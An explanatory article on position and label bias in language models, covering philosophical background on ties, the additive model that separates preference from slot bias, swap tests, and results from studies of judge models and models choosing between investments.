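# Position and order biases when language models choose between equally good options

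## Choosing when neither option is better

Position bias is a language model's tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list. It is easiest to see when the model has no other reason to prefer one option. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investments, A and B, and to reply with one letter. In 170 of these questions, A and B were identical, with the same expected return and risk. On those 170, Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B gave A an average of more than 99.9 percent of the probability it assigned to the two letters.

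That answer makes no financial difference, since both letters lead to the same thing. But people already use language models to negotiate for them and advise them on savings, where the options are often close but rarely identical. The effect is tie-breaking if the order only decides between options that the model does not otherwise rank, and this is mostly harmless to the person who asked. When the order makes the model choose an option it otherwise ranks lower, the effect is preference distortion, and a person asking about savings ends up with the worse investment. Telling the two effects apart first requires knowing what a tie is and how it can be broken.

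### Buridan's ass

A hungry donkey stands halfway between two identical piles of hay. It has no reason to prefer either pile, so it stays where it is and starves. Philosophers call the animal Buridan's ass, after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, although it appears nowhere in his works. Buridan held that a person who judges two courses of action equal can only suspend judgement and wait. His own example, according to *God's problem of multiple choice*, was a choice between two roads of equal length. Later writers invented the donkey to mock him. More than two centuries before Buridan, the Persian scholar al-Ghazali imagined a man in front of two equally tempting dates and concluded that people must have some power to single out one of two similar things.

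The donkey gets stuck because its only rule is to compare the reasons for each option and go where they are stronger. When the reasons are equal, the rule gives no answer. Allowing the verdict "equally good" does not help because, as Champagne (2015) argues in *Don't Be an Ass*, the donkey still has to walk to one particular pile, and indifference cannot explain why it went to that one. So an agent that does eat must use or be influenced by something besides the comparison of reasons. This might be a coin toss or a stiff neck that makes it easier to turn left.

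Weintraub (2012), in *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?*, distinguishes whether the ass can take a pile at all from whether it can do so rationally, two questions that the story runs together. She answers yes to both. The first question hardly arises for a language model, because the software always produces some output. It is less obvious what tips a model toward one option, as a stiff neck might tip the ass toward one pile.

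### Picking and choosing

The standard terms come from "Picking and Choosing", a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. Under their definition, quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, a person chooses when the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over" the alternatives. A person picks when she has no such differences in preference and takes one anyway. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* later gave the example of a bowl of identical candies from which you may take only one. You would rather have a candy than none but don't prefer any particular one, so you pick.

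Picking can involve high stakes. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, points to a case in the 1977 paper where a treasure lies behind one of two doors that look the same, so the person has no reason to choose one over the other. The same paper also covers picking when reasons exist but are not worth collecting, as when someone books a hotel without comparing all of them.

People often choose between equally good options by habit. Pettigrew, in *Normal Rationality*, describes a shopper who always takes the left-hand can of soup from a shelf of near-identical cans. Settling in advance how to break ties saves her from dithering and takes less effort than randomising. An observer who recorded her purchases would wrongly conclude that she prefers left-hand cans, but she adopted the habit because she does not care which can she gets.

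Philosophers disagree about whether a hidden influence undermines the distinction between picking and choosing. Leibniz thought that perceptions too small to notice always decide between the options, so nobody ever acts from true indifference. The social theorist Jon Elster suggested more modestly that a person may pick an option because of some value-neutral feature of the situation, such as that option being more eye-catching. Champagne objects that adding such a cause turns picking into choosing. This looks mistaken on the 1977 definition, because a cause need not be a preference. Sunlight on one bowl of hay can draw the donkey to it without making that hay seem any better. Stone (2011) argues more usefully in *The Concept of Picking* that an agent picks when reasons fail to single out an option and it falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. An option's place in a list could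 naturally be such a cause, but whether it affects a language model only when reasons don't settle the choice has to be measured.

### Four kinds of tie

An observer who sees only the letter "A" cannot tell which of several situations produced it.

The options may be identical, like the investment printed twice. We can then be certain that they tie without knowing how the model weighs risk against return, because any sensible weighting gives both copies the same value.

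Different options can also have equal value. A cautious investment with a low return and a bold one with a high return may be equally good for a given investor, and the philosopher Mark Balaguer treats such "torn" decisions as a separate case from picking between two cans of the same soup. Champagne finds the distinction needless, since all that matters to the puzzle is that the agent wants both equally. But the distinction matters to an experimenter, who has to establish that the two investments are equal for the model being tested. An error in that estimate will make a real preference look like an effect of order, or an effect of order look like a real preference.

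A near-tie is a pair of options that the model scores as equal or almost equal in quality. Position bias causes trouble when one option is in fact slightly better, such as an investment that returns slightly more at the same risk. The model then has a reason to prefer that option, and if it takes the worse one because it came first, position has outweighed that reason. The transcript looks just like that of a harmless choice between equal options.

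Some options may be impossible to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes its main example from the philosopher Joseph Raz: a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were equal, a legal career with slightly more pay would be better than the musical one, but to many people it does not seem to be. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they dispute what it proves. Some think that one career is better and we cannot tell which. Others think the word "better" is vague and has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par", as Mozart and Michelangelo might be in creativity.

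The answer affects which choices are justified. If a person may only choose an option that is at least as good as every other, she may choose neither career, but if it is enough that no other option is better, she may choose either. The argument can also be turned into an experiment by improving one option slightly and checking whether the chooser then picks it. If the original options were equal, the chooser should pick the improved one. If that doesn't happen, the observer still has to determine whether the options cannot be ranked or something unrelated to them is fixing the choice, which makes it harder to infer preferences from choices.

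### From scores to a letter

A language model works with tokens, the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks into which it divides text. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. A formula named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token. A single-letter answer needs only one round.

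At a given temperature, the odds between two letters depend only on the gap in their scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the model picks A about 73 percent of the time at temperature 1, ignoring other tokens. That rises to 88 percent at temperature 0.5 and falls to 62 percent at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the letter with the higher score, however small the lead. A lead of 0.01 points gives an almost even split at temperature 1 but A every time at temperature zero, so a report that a model "always picks A" means little without the temperature.

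Buchanan and Foster kept the temperature at 1, so the lopsided result for Qwen 3 14B was already in the model's scores. A split of more than 99.9 to 0.1 corresponds to a lead of more than 6.9 points. If the two scores had been equal, the random draw would have worked as a fair coin, which Buridan's donkey lacked. *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* (Shao, 2025) defends leaving a choice to a coin as rational. A language model therefore has a good built-in way to settle ties, but its scores for the identical investments were so far apart that the draw almost always picked the same one.

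Buchanan and Foster show that drawing from softmax is mathematically the same as adding random noise to each score, in proportion to the temperature, and choosing the option with the largest total. Economists have modelled human choices this way since Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s, but they have to infer a person's underlying scores, which they call utilities, from what the person does. Anyone who can run an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers are public) can read its scores directly. Buchanan and Foster treat these scores as the model's utilities. That is reasonable to the extent that the scores reflect the options, but on the identical pairs they plainly reflected something else as well.

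Each letter gets a number, so either one number is higher or the two are equal. The scores for A and B therefore cannot represent a case like Raz's lawyer, where the options cannot be ranked. Buchanan and Foster's question allows even fewer outcomes because it is a forced choice, in which the model must name one option and cannot answer "equal".

### Place, label and the swap test

Label bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its letter or name, whatever its position. Most questions list option A first, so a preference for A could come from either label bias or position bias. If option B were printed above option A, a model with a pure label bias towards A would still choose A, while a model with a pure bias towards the first position would choose B. Buchanan and Foster always listed A first, so their main results cannot separate the two biases. They report in a footnote, without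 figures, that replacing the letters with randomly selected tokens made no meaningful difference, which suggests position bias.

Position bias towards the first-listed option is called primacy, and bias towards the last-listed option is called recency. Some models fit neither pattern. On the four-option questions in *SCOPE* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku leaned towards the third option, while several ChatGPT and LLaMA models chose the first most often.

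Researchers mostly study these effects in two settings. In one, a judge model reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer. Developers use these judgments to rank chatbots and select training data, usually without an answer key to check them against. In the other, a model takes a multiple-choice test that has an answer key, and experimenters can change the position of the correct answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the correct answer in one of four slots throughout a test, then compares the results for each slot. A model that knows the material and ignores position should do equally well wherever the correct answer is.

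With two options, a simpler check is to shuffle their order and count how often the model picks the first one. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how models handle persuasion scenarios, 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45 and 58 percent of the time, and the other three favoured the second. These rates are far below 99.9 percent, but the options were not identical. The count can also miss position bias, because a model biased towards the first option on half the questions and towards the second on the other half would appear balanced.

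The swap test avoids this by working on one pair at a time. The experimenter asks the same question twice, with the two options in opposite order. Suppose the options are a short essay and a long one. If the model names the short essay both times, its answer followed the essay. If it names whichever essay came first both times, its answer followed the slot, and the two runs have produced different winners. Such a result is a reversal. (With identical options the test is idle, because the swapped question is word for word the original, and a single run already exposes the lean.)

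A reversal does not by itself prove position bias. At temperature 1, a model that scores both essays equally would pick different winners in half of all swap tests through random sampling alone. Those reversals would favor the first slot as often as the second, whereas a consistent pull towards one slot would make most of them favor that slot. If the scores are available, the experimenter can compare them directly in both orders without sampling.

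## Separating the effect of position from a preference

A model's scores for two options reflect both a preference between them and a bias towards one position. Scoring the options in both orders separates the preference from the bias, as long as the two effects add together.

### The additive model

The log-odds of an option are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other option's probability. They are zero when the two options are equally likely, positive when the option is more likely than the other, and negative when it is less likely. At temperature 1, they equal the score of the option's answer letter minus the score of the other letter.

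Suppose a model chooses between options $x$ and $y$. In the additive model, the log-odds of $x$ have two parts. The preference term $q$ stays with $x$ wherever it appears, and the positional term $b$ stays with the slot:

$$L_{\text{first}} = q + b, \qquad L_{\text{second}} = q - b$$

Here $L_{\text{first}}$ is the log-odds of $x$ when it comes first and $L_{\text{second}}$ its log-odds when it comes second. Adding the two equations removes $b$, and subtracting them removes $q$:

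$$q = \frac{L_{\text{first}} + L_{\text{second}}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{L_{\text{first}} - L_{\text{second}}}{2}$$

A positive $q$ means that the model favours $x$. A positive $b$ is primacy and a negative $b$ is recency.

If $q = 0.4$ and $b = 1.0$, the model's log-odds of choosing $x$ are 1.4 when $x$ comes first and −0.6 when it comes second, so it chooses $x$ about 80 percent and 35 percent of the time, respectively. With no positional pull, it would choose $x$ about 60 percent of the time. An experimenter who sees only the percentages for the two orders can convert them back into log-odds. Half the sum of the log-odds gives $q = 0.4$, and half their difference gives $b = 1.0$.

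This model favours $x$, but it usually picks $y$ when $y$ comes first. That happens whenever $b$ is larger than $q$, ignoring their signs. At temperature zero such a model picks the same slot every time. If $q$ is larger, it picks the same option in both orders, and position only changes how probable that choice was. The two numbers therefore bear directly on whether order merely breaks ties. If $q$ is zero, a positional term of any size is tie-breaking. If $q$ is not zero but $b$ exceeds it, one of the two orders tends to produce preference distortion. (Halving the temperature doubles both terms, so their sizes are comparable only at one temperature, but which of them is larger does not change.)

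Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver published a version of this idea in 1977, for experiments in which people compare items two at a time. They built on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score and uses the difference between two scores as the log-odds of choosing one item over the other. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply the same equation to judge models, with a separate $b$ for each judge.

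### Why one order is not enough

An experimenter who always lists $x$ first sees only that the model chooses it 80 percent of the time. Log-odds of 1.4 fit $q = 0.4$ and $b = 1.0$, but they also fit $q = 1.4$ with no position bias, or $q = -0.6$ and $b = 2.0$, which would mean the model prefers $y$. Repeating the question in the same order doesn't help, because every repetition measures the same sum, $q + b$.

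Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, analyze a method that combines conflicting verdicts from people and judge models. They prove that if a judge has one constant positional term, asking in both orders identifies it, while asking in only one order leaves preference and position confounded. The result holds however often the judge answers "tie", because the score for a tie cancels out of the log-odds between $x$ and $y$.

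A method that can identify the effect of position in principle can still estimate it poorly. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, Zhang and colleagues gave one judge a positional term of 4.0 in log-odds. Their method estimated about 2.8, which was in the right direction but too small. On real pairs of news summaries, it estimated −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, all leaning towards the second slot. A judge with a term of −4.7, forced to choose between two equally good summaries, would pick the first about 1 percent of the time. Haiku chose the second-listed summary in both orders 794 times and the first-listed summary in both orders once.

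Separating position from preference does not always require swapping every pair. For example, a judge might compare three answers, with $x$ listed before $y$, $y$ before $z$, and $z$ before $x$. If we sum the log-odds that the judge picks the first-listed answer in each comparison, each answer's score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The scores cancel, leaving $3b$, where $b$ is the judge's position bias. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that each answer has a single score and the judge has a single $b$. They also tested their method on human preference data with only 5 percent of the judges' comparisons swapped. Its predictions of people's choices remained stable, while those of a pooled method that ignored order became markedly worse.

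If a test doesn't control for the order of the options, that order can determine which one wins. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had judge models compare every pair of candidate answers to a prompt once, always in the order of a fixed list. That order was almost unrelated to quality, so with four candidates, each place on the list should win about 25 percent of the time. But Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano chose the first-listed candidate as the overall winner for 67.5 percent of prompts, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the last-listed one for 44.6 percent.

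### Forced choices hide ties

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model's forced choices are compatible with every share of ties below 100 percent that it might declare if allowed. Suppose a model that must name a winner picks $x$ 60 percent of the time and $y$ 40 percent. If it could declare a tie, it might never do so, and the split would stay at 60 to 40. But it might also declare a tie half the time, choose $x$ 30 percent of the time and choose $y$ 20 percent, which still gives a 60 to 40 split once the ties are excluded.

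The problem remains if a coin toss decides each tie. A 60 percent rate for $x$ could then include a tie share as high as 80 percent, with $x$ ahead in the other 20 percent and $y$ never ahead. When Zhang and colleagues simulated this kind of forced labelling, their estimate of the tie share was still about 10 percentage points too low after 1,000 comparisons. The error disappeared when they allowed tie labels.

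On a forced choice, a $q$ of zero could come from a language model that would call the options equal if allowed to, or from one that would rarely declare a tie and would split its verdicts evenly between them. Swapping the options can't distinguish these cases, because the log-odds don't depend on the tie share. So the additive model can measure how strongly position affects the choice, but an experimenter needs other evidence, such as verdicts that allow a tie, to establish that the language model treats the options as equal.

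### Random noise or a pull towards one slot

Experimenters often see only the verdicts, not the probabilities behind them. They can still count reversals, but random sampling causes some of these even without position bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) work out how many it can cause.

Imagine a judge with no positional pull that picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the other run. It reverses when it picks that answer in exactly one of the two runs:

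$$R_{\text{noise}} = 2p(1-p)$$

A judge that picks its preferred answer with probability $p = 0.9$ reverses on 18 percent of pairs. A judge with no preference has $p = 0.5$ and reverses on half of them, which is the highest rate for any $p$. Mixing easy and hard pairs cannot raise the overall rate above 50 percent, because it is an average of rates that are each at or below 50 percent.

Now imagine a judge that ignores the answers and takes the first slot with chance $f$. It takes the first slot twice with probability $f^2$ and the second slot twice with probability $(1-f)^2$:

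$$R_{\text{slot}} = f^2 + (1-f)^2$$

This rate is lowest, at 50 percent, when the judge picks slots by a fair coin. It rises to 82 percent when $f$ is 90 percent and to 100 percent when the judge always picks the same slot.

Awuni and colleagues ran 1,164 swap tests on each of four open-weight judges, from the Gemma 2, Yi 1.5, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Gemma reversed its verdict in 78.8 percent of its tests, far more than noise can explain. If $f$ is the share of verdicts in which Gemma chose the first slot, setting $f^2 + (1-f)^2 = 0.788$ gives an $f$ of either 88 or 12 percent. The equation treats the two slots alike, so choosing between these values requires other data. The four judges together chose the first slot in 77.8 percent of single verdicts. If Gemma had chosen it only 12 percent of the time, the other three would have had to choose it almost every time, and they would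 then have reversed on nearly every pair. They did not, so Gemma chose the first slot about 88 percent of the time.

The evidence against Yi looks much weaker by this test. Its 53.4 percent is just over the limit. A judge with a true rate of 50 percent would score that high by chance about once in a hundred such experiments, or somewhat more often because many pairs share a prompt. Llama and Qwen fall below 50 percent, and Awuni and colleagues conclude that their reversal rates alone cannot distinguish noise from mild position bias.

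The direction of the reversals can show whether they came from position or from random noise. A judge that picks the same option in both orders chooses each slot once, while a judge that reverses chooses the same slot twice. The four judges together reversed on 55.4 percent of pairs. If all of those reversals had favored the first slot, it would have won 77.7 percent of all verdicts, and it actually won 77.8 percent. Even allowing for the roughly 3 percent of verdicts that were ties, almost no reversals can have favored the second slot, whereas pure noise would have divided them evenly. The same must hold for each judge separately, so most of the reversals by Llama and Qwen also came from position.

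| Judge | Reversals | First-slot rate if the judge ignores content | First-slot rate if all reversals favour the first slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% | 88% | 89% |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% | 63% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% | no solution | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% | no solution | 71% |

The right-hand column averages 77.7 percent. The two calculations nearly agree for Gemma but are far apart for Yi, so a model that picks a slot at random with fixed odds describes Yi poorly. A fixed bias toward one slot, added to real preferences, fits better. This bias decides close pairs but is outweighed by the preferences in the others.

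The additive model also explains where the 50 percent limit comes from. Let $p_1$ be the probability of $x$ when it comes first and $p_2$ its probability when it comes second. If the two runs are independent, the chance of a reversal is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(p_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The reversal rate exceeds one half only if one probability is above 50 percent and the other below, which requires $b$ to be larger than $q$. In the example with 80 and 35 percent, the model reverses 59 percent of the time. Without the positional term, it would reverse 48 percent of the time. A reversal rate reliably above one half therefore proves that position outweighed preference on some pairs. It doesn't prove that the preference was strong, because on a perfectly tied pair even the smallest positional effect raises the rate above one half.

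### What is lost when reversals count as ties

People who use judge models usually need to pick a winner as well as measure bias. A simple rule is to ask in both orders, give an answer the win if the judge chooses it both times, and give each answer half a win if the choice changes. Awuni and colleagues use this rule, and Gondara and colleagues use it to evaluate the models they train. The rule cancels the position effect, so a judge that always picks the first slot gives every answer half a win.

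The rule also discards any preference weaker than the position bias. At temperature zero, the model with $q = 0.4$ and $b = 1.0$ chooses the first slot in both orders, so the rule records a tie even though the model favours $x$. For a judge with the same preference and a small enough $b$, the rule would record a win for $x$. The number of ties therefore depends on the judge's position bias as well as on how close the answers are, and the final scores don't show whether the judge found two answers equal or its position bias outweighed a preference.

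Awuni and colleagues saw a sign of this in their main result. They measured how much more support a judge gives to answers from its own model family than judges from other families give to those answers. The extra support was 6.7 percentage points over all pairs and 21.1 on the pairs where the judge was consistent. They rightly do not offer the larger figure as a correction, because keeping only consistent pairs selects the data by its outcome and gives Qwen, which reversed least, far more weight than Gemma. But every reversed pair counts as zero in the smaller figure, whatever preference the judge had.

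Averaging the two probabilities is less drastic, but it understates the preference. In the running example, the average of 80 and 35 percent is about 58 percent, slightly below the 60 percent that the preference alone gives. If $b$ were 3.0, the average would fall to about 52 percent. Cai and colleagues prove that averaging probabilities always keeps the preferred option ahead but shrinks its lead. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers $q$ exactly.

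Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the shrinkage in *OSCAR*. Let $D$ be the share of equal pairs on which a judge picks the first answer minus the share on which it picks the second. Near a tie, averaging over both orders multiplies the log-odds of the judge's preference by about $1 - D^2$. If a judge picks the first of two equal answers 90 percent of the time, $D$ is 0.8, and averaging leaves about 36 percent of the original log-odds.

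Leaving position out of the calculation makes a biased judge look insensitive to quality. Liu and colleagues estimated how strongly a difference in quality shifts the log-odds of a judge's verdict. Adding a positional term raised the estimate for Llama-4-Scout from 0.36 to 0.67. Across 15 judges, the shrinkage caused by omitting the term matched the formula almost perfectly, but the algebra nearly guarantees this when both orders are equally common and the answers are close in quality. Stronger evidence comes from four datasets on which the positional term cut the error in predicting unseen verdicts by 14 to 23 percent. On one of them, it also moved GPT-4 above Claude v1, in agreement with human votes.

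Correcting for position cannot recover a preference that a judge's verdicts do not reflect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer more than 99 percent of the time, and its estimated response to quality was zero even when the calculation included a term for position. Its verdicts can therefore hardly show a preference, though the probabilities behind them might.

### Where the additive model can fail

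The most important assumption is that $b$ is constant. A single swap test cannot check this, because some values of the two unknowns will always fit its two measurements. If $b$ varies between pairs, an experimenter who has the log-odds can still calculate it separately for each pair. An experimenter who has only verdicts must pool many pairs, and the resulting average may not describe any of them well. This applies to the three judges in *BayesJudge*. They ran at temperature zero, so their fitted terms describe how verdicts vary across pairs rather than how one verdict would vary if repeated.

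Gondara and colleagues report data that cast doubt on the assumption that $b$ is constant. Their judges gave graded verdicts from +2, a strong win for the first answer, to −2, a strong win for the second, with 0 for a tie. From 500 pairs per judge, each shown in both orders, they calculated an average $b$ of +0.89 for Nemotron and −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B. They then had each judge compare 4,000 answers with identical copies, so that only position could produce a winner. Nemotron's average verdict was similar to before, at +0.92. But DeepSeek declared a tie on 95.8 percent of these comparisons and Qwen on 99.6 percent, so their average verdicts cannot have been more than about 0.08 and 0.01 from zero, respectively. One constant $b$ therefore does not describe these two judges, perhaps because they recognise a repeated text.

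Graded verdicts also have a minimum and a maximum. Suppose the preference $q$ is 1.8 and the position effect $b$ is 0.9. The first slot should get 2.7 in one order, but the judge can answer no higher than 2. In the other order, the judge gives the first slot −0.9. The usual calculation then returns 1.45 for the preference and 0.55 for position, both too small. Log-odds have no such limits, but estimating them from a few verdicts causes a similar problem when the judge picks one side every time.

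The swap test also relies on the swap changing only position. If the first slot is always labeled A, $b$ combines position bias with label bias. Separating them requires another pair of questions that swap the letters but keep the options in the same positions.

Finally, $q$ includes everything that stays with an option when the order is swapped, not only its quality. A judge that favours long answers will favour the longer one in both slots, so a swap test cannot separate a preference for length from the rest of $q$. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that a majority vote over swapped orders leaves this preference uncorrected. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating length like position, on the grounds that the difference in length between the first and second answers changes sign when they trade places. However, the same answer is longer in both orders. Liu and colleagues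 instead estimate the effect of length by comparing many pairs with different gaps in length.

Likewise, $b$ includes every effect that does not move with the option when the order changes. One such effect is a tendency to choose the letter A regardless of the answers' quality. Another occurs when a judge assesses the second answer in light of the first and holds it to a stricter standard. Both could produce the same $b$.

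## Choices between identical options and options built to be equal

When a model chooses between two copies of the same option, the preference term $q$ must be zero, so any gap between the two scores is bias. Buchanan and Foster call their 170 questions of this kind placebo menus.

### The same investment twice

The study covers twelve models that answer without reasoning first. Seven have public weights: two Gemma models from Google, two Llama models from Meta, two Qwen 3 models from Alibaba, and Ministral 3 from Mistral. The other five run only on their developers' servers.

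Each investment has an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how far the actual return is likely to stray from the expected one. Returns run from 2 to 18 percent in steps of one, and standard deviations from 10 to 55 percent in steps of five. This makes 170 combinations, one for each placebo menu. The other two-option menus are also shown with the options in reverse order, to separate preference from position.

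Buchanan and Foster read the scores of the two letters directly from the models with public weights. They asked the OpenAI and Anthropic models each placebo question 20 times and counted the answers.

Economists call an agent's preferences reflexive if it treats every option as exactly as good as itself. The study measures this with a reflexivity index:

$$\mathcal{R} = 1 - \frac{|P(A) - P(B)|}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

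The index $\mathcal{R}$ is 1 when the model is equally likely to pick either letter and 0 when it always picks the same one. The index equals twice the share of the less popular letter, so the favoured letter's share is $1 - \mathcal{R}/2$.

| Model | Reflexivity index | Average share of the favoured slot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 87% |
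| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 96% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 96% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | over 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | over 99% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | over 99.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | over 99.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | over 99.9% |

Only two of the twelve come close to an even split. With 20 draws per question, even a fair coin would average about 0.82, but the OpenAI and Anthropic models are far from that. The index doesn't measure which letter a model favours, so a value near zero could also come from a model that always picks A for some investments and B for others. Among the models with public weights, six leaned towards the first option and Gemma 4 towards the second. Replacing A and B with random labels made no meaningful difference, so an option's position probably matters more than its letter.

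Small changes in wording changed the index substantially for some models. Ministral 3 gave its favoured slot 96 percent with the standard question, but 64 percent when the question presented the investments as a compact list. Gemma 2 rose from 60 percent with the standard question to 76 percent with the list, and to 91 percent with a question that used slightly different words, such as "select" for "choose". Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 4 stayed at 99.9 percent or more throughout. For models with less extreme preferences, the index depends on the prompt as well as the model.

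Training can largely remove this bias. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk and penalised it for favouring one letter over another on placebo menus. The share of choices going to its favoured slot fell from 58 percent to less than 51 percent.

### As the options draw level

Buchanan and Foster also counted reversals on pairs of different investments. They showed 180 pairs of each kind below, in both orders, to each of the seven models with public weights. The last column gives the average size of the preference term, ignoring its sign.

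| Pair | Reversals, all models | Range across models | Average preference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option has a higher return and lower risk | 0 of 1,260 | 0% | 6.1 |
| The higher return comes with higher risk | 14% | 4–20% | 4.2 |
| Both options have equal estimated utility | 42% | 27–59% | 1.8 |

These choices come from the models' scores, not from sampled answers, so position outweighed preference in every reversal.

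The figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's main text, where Buchanan and Foster write that models show position bias "only when the portfolios are exactly the same" and that the bias therefore has no economic consequence. For details they cite the table with the 14 and 42 percent. But each trade-off pair contains two different investments, so in about one trade-off in seven the order decided which one the investor would hold. Elsewhere they write more cautiously of "nearly identical options", although the two investments in a trade-off pair can be very different.

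The remark has some basis, because position has a much stronger effect on identical pairs. Qwen 3 14B had an average positional term of about 1.4 in log-odds on different investments and more than 7 on identical ones. Qwen 3 8B leaned slightly towards the first slot on one set of different investments (0.3) and towards the second slot on randomly drawn pairs (−1.0), but on identical pairs it gave the first slot 99 percent. A placebo result therefore does not reliably predict the strength, or even the direction, of the position effect when the options differ.

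### When two investments count as equal

To find pairs of equal utility, Buchanan and Foster need a formula for what an investment is worth to a model. They use

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\beta$ measures aversion to risk. They estimate $\beta$ for each model from its choices on hundreds of menus. If $\beta$ is 0.004, a return of 11 percent with a standard deviation of 15 ties with a return of 14 percent with a standard deviation of 30, because $V$ is about 9.6 for both.

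A pair that ties for one model may not tie for another. The estimates of $\beta$ range from 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3, but Buchanan and Foster describe the menus as the same for every model. On the pair above, their estimates imply that Qwen 3 8B would lean towards the riskier investment by about 0.2 in log-odds, and Ministral 3 towards the safer one by about 0.5. The formula also misses some of what the models respond to, since it accounts for 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the seven models' score gaps.

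Real preferences therefore remain in pairs that are supposed to tie. An average preference of 1.8 in log-odds is enough to pick one investment 86 percent of the time if position has no effect. (Gemma 4 may account for much of that average, since one point of utility moves its log-odds by about 1.5, against 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B.)

The reversals also suggest that these pairs were close calls rather than exact ties. Even a tiny position bias decides an exact tie, so the model should reverse its choice on nearly every one when the order is swapped. It did so on only 42 percent of these pairs and stuck with one investment on the rest. The reversal rate for exact ties is probably a good deal higher.

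An experimenter could do better by looking for each model's own point of indifference. Buchanan and Foster nearly do this in another test, where they improve an investment in steps, from worse than a reference investment to better than it, and check that the corrected log-odds cross zero. A pair from the crossing point would have a $q$ close to zero for that model, whatever formula describes its preferences.

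*Utility Engineering* (2025) uses a looser standard, treating a model as indifferent if it picks the same letter in both orders. It interprets order effects as a learned way of expressing indifference when the question does not allow "equal" as an answer. Its evidence is that averaging over both orders makes a utility formula fit the choices of many models much better. But averaging cancels a position effect whatever its cause, so the fit would also improve if position were overriding real preferences. The standard cannot detect such cases because it counts every reversal as indifference.

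### Adding an option that nobody should want

Buchanan and Foster link position bias to a second problem, violations of what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They showed each model two investments, then the same two along with a third that had a lower return and higher risk than either. The third option is no reason to reconsider the first two, so the log-odds of choosing one of them over the other should stay the same.

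The index for this test is also 1 when nothing changes and falls towards 0 as the log-odds shift. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, which means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2. Gemma 4 scored 0.122, a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster write that these scores "covary strongly" with reflexivity, and suggest that the same sensitivity to position underlies both failures.

Their table supports this only weakly. The correlation between the two indices across the twelve models is about 0.24, too low to mean much with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a reflexivity index of zero but does well when the third option appears (0.802), while Gemma 2 is among the most even-handed on identical options but does poorly with the third option (0.327).

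The size of a model's score differences may explain more. Gemma 4's scores respond most strongly to differences between investments and Llama 3.1 8B's respond least, so the same relative disturbance lowers Gemma's index more. Three fine-tuned Llama models show this directly. Buchanan and Foster trained them to differ only in the target size of the score gaps. Reflexivity stayed above 0.99 in all three, but the index for the third option fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and then to 0.50 as the gaps grew. A model with almost no position bias on identical pairs can evidently still be very sensitive to an irrelevant option.

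### Identical answers when a tie is possible

None of the twelve models could reply that the two investments were the same, but models used as judges can often declare a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of such judges, mentions in passing that its judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, but doesn't give the number of trials. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of similar answers. The same judges showed strong position bias on these pairs. Claude v1 favoured the answer shown first on 75 percent of them and GPT-4 on 30 percent, although both could have declared a tie.

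Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) developed this control into a full test in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, a title that refers to the faint signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness. They took 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, a public collection of prompts with better and worse answers, and showed each judge the better answer as both option A and option B. Three Qwen models declared a tie every time under two sets of instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose A twice under one set and never under the other. In a larger run with 485 prompts, a fourth Qwen model never chose one copy over the other, which puts its true rate of doing so below about 0.6 percent.

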